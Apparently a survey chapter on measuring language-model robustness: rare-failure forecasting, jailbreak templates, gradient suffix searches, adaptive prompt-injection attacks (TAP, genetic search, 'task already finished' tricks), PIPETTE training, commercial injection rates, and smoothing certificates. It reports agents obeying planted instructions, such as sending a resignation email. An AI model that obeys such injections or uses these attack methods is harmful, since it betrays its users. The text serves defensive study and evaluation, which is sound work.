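The team later decided that its first public account of the project had been too positive. It had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury, and it had fallen well short. After publication, one member used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The adversarially trained classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough for the passage to be accepted. The classifier had also learned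 little from the examples made with the tool. At the usual 50% cut-off, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of these examples as harmless, although most contained injuries.

The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. But it didn't conclude that adversarial training could never produce a reliable filter. That seems fair, because several plausible improvements remained untried. The team had used small models, retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, and trained mostly on borderline injuries.

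### Forecasting the worst prompt

A test can get more information from each prompt by measuring how likely the model was to fail on it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the failure probability f(x) the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply to prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is writing a particular harmful sentence, a developer can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, even if the model would write it only once in a billion replies.

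Their method uses the worst prompts in a small test to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. The statistics of extreme values suggest that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the line is equivalent to

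$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants estimated from those ten prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 halves the exponent from −8 to −4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts would have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. One reply to each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have revealed no failures.

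Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

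If the average error and the 72% figure describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the worst prompt in a deployment depends partly on chance. But the forecasts are also based on only ten prompts, and a test that small may not include the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. It is therefore better suited to forecasting accidents and unsophisticated misuse than determined attacks. It also could not establish a minimum refusal rate. Whenever the fitted line shows risk increasing with n, Q(n) approaches 1 as n grows, so the formula implies that enough prompts would include one that nearly always succeeds. The experiments support extending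 the line by a few orders of magnitude, which isn't enough to tell whether such a prompt exists for a real model.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Sometimes even the average failure rate is too small to measure by random testing. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied ways to estimate it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Both worked at ARC, whose training plan depends on such estimates. As a stand-in for a failure, they used a model producing a particular token after a random string of text. For the tokens they chose, this happened between once in 100,000 strings and once in a billion.

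One approach, *importance sampling*, draws more of the inputs likely to cause a failure and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a dangerous kind of input makes up one in a million ordinary inputs, but the tester makes it one in ten. Each failure it causes then counts as 0.00001 of a failure, because the tester has made it 100,000 times more common. If 10,000 draws include 1,000 dangerous inputs and half of these cause failures, the estimated rate is 500 × 0.00001 / 10,000, or one in two million. This estimate is correct, but the tester had to know which kind of input to draw more often. If the tester misses the dangerous inputs, the estimate may be zero.

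The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, can estimate the failure rate without finding a failing input. One version records each sample's activations just before the model chooses a token and splits them into two parts, the first of which lies along a direction that favours the rare token. It then combines each sample's first part with the second part from each of the others. With 65,536 samples, this produces about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would make the model choose the rare token.

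This works only if the two parts vary independently. The method ensures that they are uncorrelated, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, which can bias the estimate. Suppose both parts are small except on one input in 1,000, when both are large and all four combinations of positive and negative are equally likely. The parts are uncorrelated, and both are large and positive on one input in 4,000. Each is large and positive on one input in 2,000, so treating them as independent would give an estimate of one in 4 million, a thousand times too low.

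Wu and Hilton tested four estimation methods on networks with one, two and four layers, allowing each method 65,536 runs of the model. They found the true probabilities by brute force, with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each network and type of text. Importance sampling was generally more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than simple random sampling. Their error measure penalized underestimates more than overestimates, which is sensible for safety because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The penalty was about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

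These results fall far short of showing how often an agent would fail. The networks were tiny, a failure was a single token, and the inputs were random strings whose probabilities the researchers knew exactly. They also adjusted each method's raw estimates using the known answers, which a developer would not have for a real catastrophe.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation despite its lower accuracy. Training a model to reduce an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since both need examples of failure. Training it to reduce an activation-based estimate might also remove failures that nobody can find.

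### What lies behind one refusal

Many jailbreak tests generate one reply to each prompt, often by choosing the most likely token at every step. If that reply is a refusal, the prompt counts as safe, even if the model would often comply under normal sampling. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) measures some of what these tests miss.

The method builds a tree of possible replies. In the main experiments, it extends each branch with at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps, which produces no more than 256 reply openings. A judge model labels each opening harmful or safe, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. To cover an attacker who rewrites the request, it takes the highest total among the versions the attacker tries.

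Kapoor and colleagues applied this to 100 harmful requests and four models that refused all of them when always choosing the most likely token. They then put the requests into 18 jailbreak templates. "Harm score" below means the total probability of harmful beginnings:

| Model | Harm score, original requests | Requests broken by any template | Harm score, worst template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
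| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

Mistral-7B looks as safe as the other models if the test records only its most likely reply, but its harm score on the original requests is about 50 to 100 times theirs. The attack templates change the ranking. The Qwen models score low on the original requests but highest with the templates, so a low score on one wording does not imply a low score on another.

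The harm scores also partly predict how often a model gives harmful replies. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full replies to each of 540 combinations of request and template, and used a different model to judge them. The rank correlation between a combination's harm score and its rate of harmful replies ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across the four models. Choosing the template with the highest score for each request made attacks 2.6 to 7.4 times as successful as choosing one at random.

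The harm scores also helped an automated attack find different failures. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack guided by a judge's ratings succeeded in 57% of runs. A second attack used harm scores to decide which prompts to develop further, and at least one of the two attacks succeeded in 78% of runs. The harm scores were poor at picking the final prompt, though, and the judge's ratings worked much better for that.

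A low harm score cannot support a claim about a minimum refusal rate, because the method ignores the branches it discards. Even if the two tokens it keeps at each step always have a combined probability of 99%, almost 8% of the probability could be unexamined after eight steps. That is far more than the score of 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the unexamined share could be larger if the two tokens cover less. *BEAVER*, by contrast, also calculates an upper bound on what it has not explored. Eight tokens are also very few for judging a reply, since a model can start by agreeing and then refuse, or the reverse.

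### Measuring risk by the attacker's effort

Any measured success rate also depends on how hard the tester tried. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare a model that complies at once with one that complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both an attack success rate of 100%. Computer security specialists usually describe a system by its *work factor*, the effort needed to break it, and Ehghaghi and colleagues propose doing the same for language models.

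They measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Processing text with a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so the computation an attack needs depends on the size of the models it runs and how much text they process. Plotting the success rate against cumulative computation gives a *risk–compute curve*. One summary of the curve is the average amount of computation an attacker has used per request when the success rate reaches 50%.

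One study compared three attacks on ten models of up to 8 billion weights, allowing ten steps per attack. In the Qwen2.5 family, the success rate of a gradient search for suffixes fell from 99% on the model with 0.5 billion weights to 73% on the one with 7 billion, and the computation needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold. The success rate of ready-made jailbreak templates fell only from 99% to 94%, and the computation they needed rose 2.8-fold. Much of the 20-fold increase probably comes from running a larger model rather than from greater resistance, since each step of the gradient search takes roughly 15 times as much computation on a model 15 times as large.

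The comparison also shows that safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with further safety training on adversarial prompts in natural language. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 75% of the time against it, down from 98% against the original, but the suffix search's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the natural language used in training and the strange strings that the search produces. It is hard to be sure of the cause from only one pair of models. Whatever the cause, a developer who had tested only the rewriting attack would have seen only the improvement.

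The case for reporting effort is strong when attackers have limited resources, because a developer may be able to make an attack too expensive to be worthwhile long before making it impossible. But floating-point operations are an imperfect measure of cost. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot pays for queries and may risk losing the account, while the company pays to run the model. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes comparing attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model, which better reflects such an attacker's costs.

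The absolute compute figures in *Risk Under Pressure* should also be read with caution. By the paper's formula and stated text lengths, one call to the judge takes about 32 trillion operations, yet it reports that a complete template attack reached 50% success with only 8.2 trillion. The relative figures may be more reliable. None of the attacks was tailored to a particular defence, and tailored attacks generally succeed more often. When a curve never reached 50%, Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the required compute as infinite, but this means only that ten steps were not enough.

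*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) handles this case more carefully. It estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a chosen share of requests in a category such as cybercrime. The simulated attacker tries candidates one at a time, running a cheap test on each and a full test on the promising ones. If no candidate is universal, the leaderboard reports, with 95% confidence, that finding one would cost at least $14,200. This resembles the 3/n bound, with candidate attacks in place of test prompts. If n candidates all fail, at most about 3/n of similar candidates would succeed, so an attacker should expect to try at least n/3 of them. An attacker with a better source of candidates could pay much less.

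## How do trained agents hold up against attackers who adapt?

An attacker whose first injection fails can study the agent's response, rewrite the injection and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that strong adaptive attacks could get past existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers often prepare for such attackers by having a second language model write thousands of injections, then training the agent on those that work. In November 2026, He and colleagues found that an attacking model with a higher success rate often didn't provide better training data, so they designed PIPETTE, a method that rewards the attacking model for finding new kinds of attack.

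### Do more successful attacks make better training data?

The comparison used two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each takes a copy of the agent's own model and trains it to write injections by trial and error. The copy writes a group of candidates for the same injected task, and the tool places each one in material that a simulated agent reads. A candidate earns a reward r of 1 if the agent carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. Its score is

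$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes candidates with positive scores more likely. If 4 of 16 candidates succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. An attacking model that finds one trick that works on many tasks can therefore keep scoring well by repeating it.

Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 560 simulated tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. PISmith succeeded at least once on 385 tasks (68.75%) and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 187 tasks (33.39%) and produced 4,282.

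He and colleagues then trained separate copies of the agent on each collection, using imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, the agent learns to take the same actions with the injection present as it took without it. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. They repeated the experiment with Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

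Every trained agent faced three attacks absent from its training, on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark. ChatInject is a fixed attack that disguises an injection as part of the chat's own formatting. The other two are adaptive. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) builds a tree of rewritten injections and drops the unpromising branches, with up to 250 attempts per task. A genetic search creates new injections from earlier ones, with up to 248 attempts. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks worked on. Its last column is for agents trained on the attacks that PIPETTE collected.

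| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |

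PISmith's larger collection of successful attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. For the eight-task difference in the first row, a standard test that treats the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.1. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly calls the experiment a small test. The results are decent evidence that a larger collection doesn't reliably produce a safer agent, but weak evidence that it produces a worse one.

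### Many wordings of the same trick

The proposed explanation is that both tools kept finding the same few strategies. One is to claim that the user's task is already finished and then give a new task. An attacking model can reuse this trick on hundreds of tasks by changing the email address, the account number and the surrounding sentences. The agent may then learn to resist it very well while remaining vulnerable to others.

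Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. PISmith rewards less predictable text, though it reduces this reward once attacks start to succeed. RL-Hammer can reward injections that share few words with each other or have distant embeddings. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the attacking model earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the start.

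To measure variety by strategy, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. They converted each description into a vector and looked for a small set of shared strategies that could reproduce all the vectors:

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}$$

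The columns of X are the description vectors, the columns of D are the strategies (32 in the experiments), and Γ contains the weight of each strategy in each description. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises using many strategies at once, so each description is a combination of a few.

A second language model then judges how fully the closest strategies in this dictionary explain a new injection, and its rating becomes a score E between 0 and 1. When the researchers built dictionaries from RL-Hammer's attacks, the average score on unseen ChatInject injections levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B. With PISmith's attacks, the average score stopped rising or fell after the first two updates, even as the dictionary grew.

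PIPETTE uses the same score to reward new strategies. In addition to the usual reward for success, the attacking model receives

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

where s is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails. A reworded version of a familiar trick has a score near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. A working injection with E = 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed injection earns nothing however original it is, which stops the attacking model from collecting the reward by writing nonsense. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacking model can't profit by returning to a trick it used earlier.

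With this reward, the average score on unseen ChatInject injections reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-8B. Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks did best in all four rows of the table. But PIPETTE's collection was both the largest and the most varied, with 8,299 working injections against Qwen3-4B. Variety may therefore not account for the whole improvement, and He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker results. Nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgements.

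### Teaching the agent to finish the user's task

The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent to reason through two checks before each action. The agent first checks the latest material it has read for any instruction or attempt to change the task, then confirms that every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. An email may supply the address to use, for example, but it can't authorise the agent to start forwarding files.

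The main reward is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the injected task, and 0 otherwise. This gives the same score to an agent that steals the files and one that ignores the injection but stops work early, although the two need different corrections. PIPETTE therefore also scores individual tokens. During training the developer knows exactly where the injection is, so the algorithm can add a note telling the agent to ignore it, or a similar note telling the agent to obey it. The score for each token is

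$$\ln \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{note to ignore the injection})}{P(\text{token} \mid \text{note to obey the injection})}$$

If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the first note and 0.1 with the second, its score is about 1.8, and training reinforces it. A token that begins the theft would have a negative score. A note's format might change the agent's behaviour regardless of its content, and using the same format for both notes reduces this effect. The notes are available only during training.

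Most of the protection came from the basic reward, which alone reduced ChatInject's success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46.19% to 3.57%. Adding the two checks lowered it to 2.38%, and adding the token scores lowered it to 1.43%. The checks had a larger effect on how often the agent completed the user's task under attack, raising that rate from 45.48% to 56.90%. On 97 tasks with no injection, the original agent completed 60, the agent trained on the basic reward 58, and the fully trained agent 63. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that the full method achieved its robustness by making the agent refuse tasks.

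### Fixed and adaptive attacks

He and colleagues tested the full PIPETTE method on four models with five fixed attacks from AgentDojo. The attacks' average success rate was between 0.43% and 0.48% on three of the models. On the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, it was 2.24%, down from 47.29%. A filter called PromptGuard blocked the ChatInject attack slightly better than PIPETTE on Qwen3-4B, but it discarded suspicious material that the agent often needed. Under that attack, the agent completed 16% of users' tasks with PromptGuard and 58% with PIPETTE.

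Adaptive attacks were more successful. They targeted three of the models on the same 40 tasks, and a task counted as broken if any attempt worked. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD in the table are earlier training methods. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to prioritize trusted instructions.

| Model and defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-8B**, no defence | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
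| PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B**, no defence | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B**, built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The results on Qwen3.6-27B show why fixed attacks are a poor way to compare defences. Fixed attacks had almost the same average success rate against SecOPD and PIPETTE (0.52% and 0.48%), but the genetic search broke six times as many tasks with SecOPD as with PIPETTE. With PIPETTE, the share of user tasks this model completed during the adaptive attacks fell from 97.5% to about 89%.

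The experiment also puts an upper limit on each agent's refusal floor. The researchers ran the agents at temperature zero, so each agent always chose its most likely next token. The same input therefore produces practically the same behaviour every time, and an injection that works once should keep working. The genetic search found at least one working injection for every PIPETTE-trained agent. On any set of inputs that includes those injections, the floor at this setting is close to zero, even though the attacks failed on 90% to 100% of tasks. With ordinary random sampling, the agents might sometimes refuse the same injections.

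A more capable attacker would probably have found more weaknesses. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing about PIPETTE. An attacker who knew how the defence works, as the threat model allows, could target the second check, for instance by presenting the theft as a step the user's task requires. PIPETTE also collects its attacks from the original model and trains the agent only once, so it can't discover weaknesses that appear during training. Repeating the process may be difficult, because the attacking model learns from successful attacks and the trained agent allows very few.

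### How much can 40 selected tasks show?

TAP failed on all 40 tasks against the PIPETTE version of Llama-8B. Even if the tasks were independent and drawn at random, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. The genetic search succeeded on four tasks against GPT-OSS-20B, and the corresponding upper limit is about 21%.

The tasks weren't a random sample, though. Testing all 420 AgentDojo tasks this way could have taken up to 209,160 runs per agent, so He and colleagues focused on tasks where a fixed attack had already worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B. They preferred cases where that agent had also finished the user's task, then took ten from each of AgentDojo's four groups in order of ID number. The 7% figure therefore doesn't bound the success rate across AgentDojo, let alone across the tasks people give to real agents.

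The cases were also not independent. All ten involving the workplace messaging app Slack used the same injected task, as did seven of the ten travel cases. An agent that learned to recognise that task during training could pass all ten Slack cases. The effective sample would then be smaller than 40 and the bound weaker than 7%.

The selection probably makes the success rates higher than they would be across all 420 tasks, at least for Qwen3-4B. Its effect on the other models' rates is less certain because they may have different weaknesses. TAP succeeded on only three of the 40 tasks against the undefended Llama-8B, so reducing that number to zero through training is an improvement of three tasks. The selection could also have left out tasks on which training made an agent easier to attack.

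### Injection rates on commercial models

Anthropic publishes more detailed injection results than most developers, including separate figures for the model alone and for the model with extra safeguards around it. In the table, the results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic. Those for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reports on the February and May 2026 system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.

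| Model and type of agent | Success measured | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | per attempt | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | on one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | within 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.8, browser | per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

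The figures without safeguards are the relevant ones for judging what training has achieved. Without safeguards, attacks on the Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded almost a third of the time, so most of the finished product's protection came from outside the model. That rate was higher than Opus 4.5's, but Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker in the later test, so the newer model wasn't necessarily weaker.

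A 0% attack success rate can also fail to carry over to later models. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing Anthropic's June system card, reports a 2.09% success rate for coding attacks on the later Opus 4.8. The rate for Claude Fable 5, released in June, was 0.41%. The attacker in that test had 200 attempts per scenario and adapted to the model's responses.

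Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan that compared models from different developers. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates within 15 attempts were 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

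Repeated attempts helped attackers more against an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate within 100 attempts would be about 99%. The gap suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

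OpenAI reports its results as robustness scores, where higher is better. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's October 2026 scores for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, which implies that about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. Whether that would hold against an adaptive attacker depends on how OpenAI chose the attacks. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI gave the earlier GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 against attacks it already knew, down from 0.998 for the model before it. That is a failure rate of 3.7%, while Gray Swan's attackers broke the same model 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts.

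Google's newest models did best on Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* when it launched in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public. The tracker draws its attacks from public competitions and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. These precautions make the comparison between models more trustworthy, but the results don't show how well Gemini would resist someone who spent weeks attacking it in particular.

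### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

In December 2025, OpenAI and a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both said that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It adds that the nature of the attack makes deterministic security guarantees difficult.

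David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gave a more specific reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form meant for ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and an attacker's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Training can teach it to give less weight to instructions in the email, but nothing forces it to ignore them.

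This explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over, but it doesn't prove that every trained model must fail, since a model could in principle learn to ignore every injection without any built-in barrier. David C therefore says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to be wary of products that claim to stop them.

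The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Opus 4.8 had already achieved the same result in one configuration, with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent and random, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, an organisation that ranks software security risks, still put prompt injection first for language models in August 2026.

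### Is a low success rate enough?

Many security measures are useful without a guarantee. Locks and fraud checks make crime harder, and companies don't demand proof that no email could deceive their staff. OpenAI takes this view of prompt injection. It says it wants people to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", and it expects repeated rounds of attack and training to keep making attacks harder.

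OpenAI trained its own attacking model by reinforcement learning and gave it access to the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. The attacking model tries each injection in a simulator and revises it before making a final attempt. In one case it planted an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks of this kind and released the new version to all Atlas users. Few incidents are known, which may mean that such measures work, that few criminals have tried, or that victims haven't noticed.

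Low success rates are especially valuable when someone is watching for failed attacks. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads the defender to shut the attacker out. If attempts are independent, the attacker's overall chance of success is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1 - s)\,d}$$

With d = 0.1, an attacker would eventually succeed 82% of the time at the 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and about 5% of the time at the 0.5% rate with safeguards. This would be a large improvement for the people using the agent, and a developer could make it without guaranteeing a minimum refusal rate.

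The calculation assumes that the defender sees the attacker's failed attempts. But an attacker with an account can practise on their own copy of the agent, then send victims only the injection that works. Scale also helps the attacker. If a million agents read the same malicious web page and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, about 5,000 will obey. The comparison with a careful colleague is weakest here, because a trick that deceives one employee may fail on the next, whereas every copy of an agent has the same weights and probably the same weakness. Cross cites EchoLeak, a real vulnerability that let attackers extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user doing anything.

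Whether a low failure rate is acceptable therefore depends on what a successful attack can do. A 0.5% failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but not for one that can transfer a company's money unsupervised. OpenAI advises people to keep agents logged out of accounts they don't need and to review purchases and emails before approving them. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the agent can do, and says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

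## What do formal robustness certificates cover?

Showing that an agent's minimum refusal rate is high requires a certificate, because a successful attack can only show that it is low. The main way to certify a large model is *randomized smoothing*, which needs no knowledge of the model's internals. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and combines the results, usually by majority vote. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed a version for images that leaves out random pixels. Their median certificate covered changes to 8 pixels for handwritten digits and 16 pixels for photographs. The same idea works for text, with tokens in place of pixels.

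### Smoothing a prompt

Suppose a prompt x has n tokens, and we make altered copies of it by keeping k randomly chosen tokens in place and blanking out the rest. Let p(x) be the probability that the model refuses such a copy. If an attacker replaces d tokens of x to produce x′, how much lower than p(x) can p(x′) be?

Imagine making one copy of each prompt, keeping the same k positions in both. If the attacker changed none of those positions, the two copies are identical and the model refuses both with the same probability. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the positions, and C(n−d, k) of them avoid every replaced token. In all other cases, the worst possibility is that the model always refuses the copy of x and never refuses the copy of x′. Therefore

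$$p(x') \ge p(x) - \left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

Suppose a model refuses 95% of the copies of a 100-token prompt, where each copy keeps ten tokens chosen at random. If an attacker replaces two of the prompt's tokens, a copy leaves out both with probability 90/100 × 89/99, or 80.9%. The refusal rate can therefore fall by at most 19.1 percentage points, to 75.9%.

| Tokens replaced | Copies containing none of them | Refusal rate on copies is at least |
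|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 58.4% | 53.4% |
| 6 | 52.2% | 47.2% |

The majority verdict remains a refusal as long as the last column is above 50%, so the bound certifies the refusal for up to five replaced tokens.

The bound holds for every prompt that differs from the original in at most five places, including prompts nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁰ of these. Training examples alone could not rule out a model that always complies with one untested prompt, but smoothing can, because the decision is based on copies of that prompt with 90 tokens missing, and most of those copies could equally have come from the original. The bound doesn't depend on how the model works or how the attacker chose the replacements, but it does require that the attacker can't predict which tokens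 each copy will keep.

A vote among a limited number of copies can still go wrong by chance. If the model refuses each copy independently with probability p above one half, a vote among N copies produces the wrong verdict with probability at most

$$e^{-2N(p - 1/2)^2}$$

For a refusal floor of 0.99, 35 copies are enough when p = 75.9%, but the system needs about 2,000 when p = 53.4%. At the lower p, if an attacker can make 1,000 attempts, each with fresh random copies, keeping their overall chance of success below 1% takes about 5,000 copies per attempt.

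A copy with ten tokens is useless for answering a question, so a practical system would use the vote only to decide whether to refuse. If the vote was against refusing, the system would answer the full prompt.

### When the 95% is an estimate

A 100-token prompt has about 17 trillion possible copies that keep only ten tokens, so a developer has to estimate the refusal rate from a sample. If the sample happens to contain a higher share of refusals than the full set, using the raw estimate would overstate the certificate. The usual correction is a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the true refusal rate at which a sample with at least as many refusals as observed would occur only 1% of the time.

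If the model refuses 95 of 100 sampled copies, the lower bound is 87.4%. Replacing five tokens could then reduce the refusal rate to 45.8%, so the certificate covers only four replacements. If the model refuses 950 of 1,000, the lower bound is 93.2% and the certificate covers five again. In either case, there is up to a 1% chance that the certificate is wrong because of an unrepresentative sample.

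### Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM

The first certificates for language-model safety date from 2023. That year, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al.) introduced *erase-and-check*, a deterministic method. To defend against hostile suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it removes 20 tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time. A safety filter checks the full prompt and all 20 shortened versions, and the system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

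If an attacker added 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of the versions is the request by itself. The attack can therefore succeed only if the filter would have missed the request without any suffix. The certified detection rate is thus at least as high as the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful requests, which is easy to measure. On a standard set of these requests, a filter based on Llama 2 detected 92%, and a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose detected 100%. With these filters, the procedure labelled 97% and 98% of safe prompts correctly, respectively.

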